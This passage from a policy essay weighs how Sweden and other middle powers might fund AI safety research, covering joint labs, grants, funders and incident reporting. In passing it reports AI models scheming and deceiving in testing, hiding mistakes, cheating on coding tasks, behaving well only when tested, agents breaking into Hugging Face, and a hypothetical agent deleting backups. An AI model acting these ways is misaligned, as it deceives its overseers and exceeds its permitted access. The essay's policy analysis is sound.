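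A joint lab at the frontier could also intensify the race. In a 2013 model of competition between AI developers, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman assumed that each team could move faster by taking fewer precautions and that the first to succeed would gain a decisive advantage. They found that adding teams could increase the danger, especially when taking risks mattered more than skill. The model is very simple, but it suggests that the partnership would have trouble gaining influence over a company like OpenAI without also giving it more reason to hurry. A partnership a year behind OpenAI would do little of either, and drawing level would increase both.

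The additional pressure might be small, since several American and Chinese companies are already competing. Governments could also instruct a public lab to slow down under an international agreement, which may be easier than persuading a private company. But distributed training would make such an agreement harder to verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors would have to monitor many smaller clusters as well as the largest data centres.

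The lab might also start behaving like its competitors. Abecassis and colleagues promise members economic growth and stronger armed forces, and urge them to act before the opportunity passes. Leicht would copy the structure of today's leading labs, because no other structure has produced a frontier model, and would recruit most of the technical staff from those labs. Neither plan does much to protect the lab from the pressures that lead companies to hurry. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to benefit humanity, then created a commercial arm in 2019 to pay for its work.

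Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey accept that a partnership would not be "safety-leaning by default". Suppose its members have spent $300 billion, the project is late, and testers find that the new model sometimes hides its mistakes. Ministers would face great pressure to release it anyway. The founding treaty could let an independent testing body block a release. The memo makes responsible development a goal but doesn't propose such a veto.

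The $125 billion a year that Leicht's project would cost could instead pay for 3,500 funds the size of the Alignment Project. The alignment field couldn't absorb that much money, and governments that refused to build a lab wouldn't give the savings to alignment researchers. But 1 per cent of one year's cost would pay for about 35 such funds, which is probably still more than the field could use well at first.

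Competition for people may do more harm than competition for money. Leicht's budget includes about 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, far more than the British AI Security Institute can pay. At those salaries, a new frontier lab could hire many of the people safety institutes and universities need most.

### A shared laboratory that doesn't chase the frontier

Countries could instead build a joint research laboratory with its own compute, without trying to match OpenAI. Chatham House recommends research consortia that share talent and compute. Brookings proposes pooling large training runs, some research on general-purpose models, testing, and carefully governed data, but mainly to support industry and critical services such as hospitals and power grids. It thinks a serious effort like this would still cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. A laboratory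 for safety research could be much smaller.

Suppose five countries rented 2,000 H100s at $3 an hour per chip and hired 100 researchers at SEK 2 million each a year, the earlier estimate for London. The chips would cost about $53 million a year and the researchers $20 million, so each country would pay about $15 million, or SEK 150 million. That is five times the annual running cost of the proposed Swedish institute, but less than a third of the government's yearly AI and data package.

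With 2,000 chips, the laboratory could train the 13-billion-parameter model from the earlier cost table in about seven hours. In two weeks it could train more than forty versions, each with one change to the data or the training method, and find out which changes made the model more likely to deceive its users. It could also train a model on the scale of Kimi K2.5 in about twelve weeks. Unlike the British institute's testers, the laboratory's researchers could follow every step of training.

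CERN is a better model for such a laboratory than for a frontier lab, because the laboratory's members would share expensive equipment and publish what they learned. They could also contribute computer time instead of cash. The largest of the EU's AI factories will have up to 25,000 H100-equivalents, according to the think tank interface, so 2,000 of them would be 8 per cent of that site's capacity. The laboratory would do best to keep its chips at one site, since splitting a run between two supercomputers more than tripled the training time in the experiment by Palanciyan and colleagues.

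Leicht regards half measures as useless, but he is objecting to a sovereign lab that trails the frontier, which would leave its members without an equivalent if foreign suppliers withheld their best models. A research laboratory wouldn't replace those models either, but that wouldn't be its purpose. Its main weakness is that its findings, like those from research on open-weight models, might not apply to the strongest closed models. It could also discover better training methods that help frontier labs move faster, so it would need a policy on what to publish.

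The larger danger is probably that ministers who wanted jobs and products could gradually turn the laboratory into another industrial programme, especially if it shared a building with one. The founding agreement should therefore state that the laboratory exists to publish safety research and will sell nothing. Sweden could test its partners' interest by offering a fixed share of Mimer's computing time and asking four other countries to match it.

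## Does the money change what frontier labs do?

A laboratory that publishes only safety research makes frontier models safer only if the companies that train them use its results. The same is true of most grants, fellowships and shared funds that a middle power could pay for. Four things have to happen for the money to make a model safer. The grant must produce research that nobody would otherwise have done, and the result must work on the models that labs are building now. Somebody at a lab must learn of it. The lab must then adopt it, either because it wants to or because a government or public pressure leaves it little choice.

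### From a grant to a lab's practice

If these steps have chances of 60, 50, 50 and 20 per cent, 3 per cent of grants would change what a lab does. SEK 100 million would pay for 40 grants at the British Challenge Fund's maximum of £200,000 and lead to about 1.2 changes, at about SEK 83 million each. That could still be good value, because one change in training reaches everyone who uses the model.

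The percentages are guesses, but they help show what a funder could improve. If a lab's engineers helped choose the question and saw early results, the last two chances might rise to 90 and 40 per cent, and the same money would lead to about four changes. But the first chance would probably fall, because a lab or a philanthropist might well have paid for a project the lab wanted so much. If it fell from 60 to 30 per cent, the money would lead to about two changes instead of four.

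Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the European Union legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Almost everywhere else, outside researchers have to persuade labs to change what they do.

### Where outside research has made a difference

The clearest case involving a release is Claude Opus 4. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research, a London group with philanthropic funding, had tested an early version and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic released a later version and said further work had largely fixed the problem. But Anthropic had seen much the same behaviour in its own tests, so it might have fixed the model without Apollo.

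Government testers have led companies to change the safeguards around their models. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that American government testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that operates a computer, and that it had fixed both within one business day. Anthropic wrote that one attack government testers found had led it to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. Both companies had given the testers unusual access.

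The discovery of emergent misalignment should most interest a country without special access to frontier labs. Betley and colleagues, several of them at the philanthropically funded non-profit Truthful AI, made it as ordinary OpenAI customers. They found that training a model to write flawed code could make it misbehave on unrelated tasks, but that this effect disappeared when the training examples gave a legitimate reason for the flaws. Other researchers developed this observation into inoculation prompting. If a model is likely to learn to cheat on programming tasks during training, its instructions say that cheating is acceptable in that exercise. The model may still cheat there, but it is less likely to become dishonest elsewhere. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had begun using the method to train Claude. Its own researchers had helped develop the method, so the outsiders deserve only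 part of the credit.

Outside research has also influenced testing policy. When Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it thanked ARC Evals, the donor-funded group now called METR, for ideas behind its commitments. Other companies later published similar frameworks, though outsiders can't easily check whether companies keep these promises.

In 2026 OpenAI brought in two outside groups after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of them, Redwood Research, depends on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The grant meant that experienced investigators were available when OpenAI needed them. Their work gave the public a better account of the incident, but that doesn't show that it changed how OpenAI trains its models.

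### Where it has not

Donors paid for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley to spend years on the mathematics of idealised agents. This research would not have happened without their money, and people at the labs knew about it, but little of it applied to the large neural networks that the labs went on to build. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), one author's dataset of 323 events in the field, records that MIRI moved from technical research to communications and policy in 2024.

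A developer can also adopt a finding without solving the problem. FAR.AI discovered that a simple strategy could beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. KataGo's developer trained it against the strategy, and the researchers then found new ways to win. FAR.AI says in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that its findings inform how frontier labs "should approach safety", which is not a claim that the labs have changed anything.

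Even researchers inside a lab can fail to get what they need, so a team in Uppsala can't expect more commitment from OpenAI than the company gave its own staff. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured, to be used over four years. It disbanded the team the following May.

Nobody seems to have systematically counted how often outside research changes a lab's practice, and most of the positive cases come from the labs' own accounts. Labs want to appear responsive and grantees want to appear useful, so both probably report failures less often than successes. The British institute's tests seem to be the only documented cases in which a middle power's research funding changed how a frontier lab trains, tests or releases a model.

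### Research that labs adopt too eagerly

The most widely adopted idea from safety research is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the main model learns to give answers that the second model rates highly. The method can teach a goal that nobody knows how to write down. In 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

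RLHF also made language models much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT followed later that year. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 papers on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time it was a standard method and no longer mainly a safety topic.

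Critics say this work helped start the commercial race. Christiano has argued that others would soon have developed the method anyway, and that research on harder alignment problems depended on it. There is no way to test what would have happened without this work.

Research improves safety when it advances safety methods more than the systems they are meant to control. Suppose a reliable way to detect deception is 24 months away and models dangerous enough to need it are 36 months away, leaving a margin of 12 months. A project that brings the detector forward by three months and the models by one widens the margin to 14 months. If the effects are reversed, the margin shrinks to 10. A funder can't measure these effects precisely, but it can ask applicants what their results would offer someone who cared only about building a more capable model.

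The risk is greatest for the results that labs adopt most readily, because labs need no persuasion to use a method that improves their product. An experiment showing that a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested has less commercial appeal and is probably safer to publish, but it is also easier for a lab to ignore. A government that funds such work should plan how to publicise the results and who will ask the labs for a response.

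Paying a lab directly is even riskier. In 2017 Coefficient Giving gave OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million for general support. The donor could not prevent OpenAI from becoming one of the fastest competitors in the field.

### How much money there already is

Philanthropic funding is growing quickly. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. The other figures in the table come from the *ai safety funder bulletin* and are partly guesses. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, ranks second for 2026 because the bulletin doubled Longview's total for the first half of the year.

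| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | Up to $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Three smaller funders | $6 million | $30 million |
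| Total | About $490 million | About $1.8 billion |

Some money appears twice because these funders also give to one another, and some pays for training and policy work instead of research. The estimate for the OpenAI Foundation is especially uncertain. The foundation plans to give at least $1 billion in 2026, but that includes medicine, jobs and community programmes, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In 2024 it gave $7.6 million in total.

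Governments spend less. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists $159 million for the UK AI Security Institute, $74 million for ARIA, $36.5 million for Canada, $20 million for the US National Science Foundation and $19.7 million for Australia. If these sums cover 2023 to mid-2026, together they average about $90 million a year. The paper's figures don't support its conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Its dataset contains $335 million in grants from all sources for 2024 to mid-2026, while Coefficient Giving alone committed $519 million in 2024 and 2025. The dataset seems to include a larger share of government grants than of private ones.

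Frontier labs don't publish comparable accounts. In her March 2026 column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Parmy Olson wrote that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. If that meant 300 people at $1 million a year each, their pay would total $300 million a year, excluding compute. Her estimate is rough and depends heavily on who counts as a safety researcher.

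SEK 100 million is about $10 million, or 2 per cent of the philanthropic total for 2025 and 0.6 per cent of the total for 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, which is more than SEK 100 million a day. It also approved a first grant of $10 million for an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety, twelve days after first discussing it. In 2020, the same sum would have made Sweden one of the largest funders. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk that year.

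Much more funding may follow. Anthropic has said it will commit 5 per cent of its shares, which could be worth around $70 billion, to a public benefit fund, according to Digital Journal's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares as planned. Only part of this would go to AI safety, and the pledged shares would be worth much less if their price collapsed.

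Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' share prices. A fall in Anthropic's value could leave its critics short of money just as the company was cutting its own safety staff. Swedish tax revenue would fall much less, so a government could make a modest contribution more valuable by promising it for ten years.

### Are people scarcer than money?

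Coefficient Giving says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that staff time is the main limit on its growth. In May 2026 one of its grantmakers wrote in a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that a new colleague would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year.

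One commenter disagreed and named five organisations, including METR and Apollo, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund moves millions of dollars on the advice of people it hires for a month or two, sometimes without long experience in AI safety. The grantmaker replied that an organisation with a funding gap might be waiting for Coefficient Giving to review it, or its next project might not be good enough to compete with others. It might also want to rely less on a single donor, and money from other donors was scarcer.

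That last reason is encouraging for Sweden. An evaluation group that gets 80 per cent of its income from one foundation might value a Swedish grant more than the same amount from that foundation, because the Swedish money would make it less risky to disagree with its main donor.

Demand in open calls is harder to interpret. The Alignment Project shortlisted 41 proposals that it didn't fund. At its average grant, they would have cost about £18 million, more than twice SEK 100 million, so there were plausible projects waiting for money. But the reviewers may have rejected some for good reasons, and other funders may have supported the rest. Applications also come mostly from people who already have a team and an idea, so they don't show whether the field has enough mentors for newcomers.

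More money could draw in scientists from other subjects. *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), by the economist Kyle Myers, estimates how much money it takes to get scientists to change what they work on. Myers looked at US National Institutes of Health funding reserved for specified topics, and compared those topics with scientists' earlier publications. Scientists were less likely to apply the further a topic was from their own work, but more likely to apply when more money was on offer. He compared the sizes of these two effects to calculate how much money would make up for a given change of direction.

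Getting scientists to change direction even slightly took a substantial amount of money. A scientist who switches has to read a new literature, find new collaborators and perhaps give up a lead in her old field. Myers also found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants seemed more productive, which might more than make up for the extra cost. The study covers biomedical researchers, many of whom have laboratories they can't easily convert. A doctoral student in machine learning has invested much less and should be cheaper to attract.

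A call for alignment research with ordinary grants will therefore mostly reach people who already work on something similar. A statistician who studies rare failures in power grids can estimate rare failures in chatbots without starting again, so a Swedish funder could begin with related fields like this. It should expect to pay more for a senior scientist from a more distant field, and to wait longer for results.

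Competition for leaders is also increasing. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving also encourages its grantees to offer higher salaries. A small country that tried to outbid them would mostly move researchers from one safety organisation to another, whereas training new researchers and recruiting from neighbouring fields increases the number of people working on safety.

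### Leicht's case against steering the frontier

Anton Leicht, who estimated the cost of the joint frontier lab, thinks people worried about AI risk are asking middle powers to do the wrong thing. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that these countries can't steer development in the United States and China, and that trying to do so is harmful.

His main example of failure is the EU's AI Act, whose enforcement has been delayed repeatedly. He expects that any frontier developer will enlist the American government against a rule it finds too burdensome. He thinks that calls at the United Nations for "red lines" in AI have barely reached the people in power. Foreign rules had a better chance when mid-level officials could negotiate them without much attention, but AI is now too prominent for that.

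Leicht thinks the harm is to credibility. American opponents can dismiss safety measures as European imports. Advocates who ask their own government to use its limited influence in Washington on a global cause appear to neglect the national interest, so ministers stop listening to them on subjects where they could help. Leicht wants them to work instead on protecting their countries against misuse of AI, the economic effects of its spread, and international stability.

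In the legal part of their reply, Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that the EU's code of practice works better than Leicht suggests. Its safety measures apply to the model itself, and making a separate model for each market is expensive, so companies that sign the code may follow it everywhere. They also cite the opposite view, that a company can sell an identical model everywhere and supply the extra paperwork only in Europe. Their own results give Leicht some support. Although sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the four areas studied, only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law.

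Forethought, a research group, disagrees with him about leverage. It wants middle powers to keep as much economic and military strength as they can and use it to secure a promise that superintelligent AI won't help the United States or China disempower them. Such a promise would be of little use unless someone could check a model for hidden loyalties, which is a research problem on which a middle power's interests differ from those of the lab's home country.

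Leicht's examples are laws, treaties and diplomatic pressure, and his argument applies less well to research grants. A rule has to overcome a lab's resistance, whereas Anthropic adopted inoculation prompting because it was useful. A joint experiment between a university and a lab is also the kind of quiet cooperation between specialists that he thinks used to work. Politics can still disrupt such cooperation, as when the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the British institute, but labs can use a published method without permission from the American president or anyone else.

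Other parts of his argument apply fully to research. A talented person in Stockholm who works on alignment can't spend the same year protecting Swedish hospitals, and people who can do either job well are scarce. A Swedish finance minister may also be as reluctant to fund improvements to an American company's product as to pay salaries in London, since Sweden would benefit whether or not it contributed.

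Leicht himself argues for some research funding. He wants middle powers to speed up technologies that protect against harmful uses of AI, and sees European rearmament as an opportunity to pay for them. He warns that the projects must clearly serve the country that funds them, because "no middle power wants to bankroll tech that lets US AI development speed ahead".

Defensive technology can also help without a frontier lab adopting anything. A Swedish region could protect its hospitals with a tool that finds and repairs flaws in its software, or use a system that detects engineered viruses in waste water. But these tools can't make a model honest or keep it under human control. If the main danger comes from the models themselves, defence gives alignment researchers more time but can't replace their work.

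### Public goods that nobody else provides

Another proposal is for middle powers to fund things the whole field needs, such as incident data, outside monitoring of labs, auditing tools and forecasts. Companies have little reason to fund these themselves, because goods that everyone can use are hard to sell and labs have little interest in paying for better records of their own mistakes.

Forecasting is no longer an obvious funding gap. Coefficient Giving has made a new grant to Epoch AI of $68 million over three years, more than double what it gave Epoch over the previous four years. SEK 100 million would be useful, but Epoch AI would continue without it.

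At least one established organization, the American non-profit Future of Life Institute, already monitors labs by grading them on safety. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Mistral, the leading European company, came last. If the grades put pressure on companies, it wasn't enough to stop xAI from falling, and Meta may have improved for other reasons. The institute also campaigns for strict limits on AI, which gives companies an excuse to ignore a bad grade. Coefficient Giving's recruitment post lists a highly credible company scorecard among the projects it would like someone to start. A university in a small, neutral-minded country could run one, publishing its criteria and staying out of campaigns.

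The UK AI Security Institute set a good precedent for auditing tools in 2024 when it released Inspect, free software for testing AI models. METR has since moved its own evaluations to Inspect. A testing tool is useful as soon as evaluators outside the labs adopt it, so its value depends less on whether the labs do. Sweden could pay for additions such as Swedish-language tests, or for maintenance, which rarely attracts donors because it produces nothing new to announce.

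Incident data may be the best opportunity. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but it relies heavily on public reports, so some of the increase may come from greater press attention. Schwab and colleagues found that incident reporting rules generally don't cover near misses or combine small incidents that add up to a serious problem. A near miss might be an agent that tried to delete a hospital's backups and failed only because it lacked permission. The press wouldn't hear about it, but fifty such reports about the same model would be an important warning.

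Aviation has solved a similar problem. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential near-miss reports from American pilots for the aviation regulator, removing the pilots' names before sharing what it learns. Pilots are more willing to report a mistake to an organisation that can't punish them. Sweden could start with its own public authorities, which don't need a lab's consent to report what an AI system did on their networks. At SEK 1.5 million a person, a team of five would cost SEK 7.5 million a year. If other Nordic countries used the same reporting form, the team would soon have enough cases to show a developer that a fault wasn't confined to one hospital with a badly configured system.
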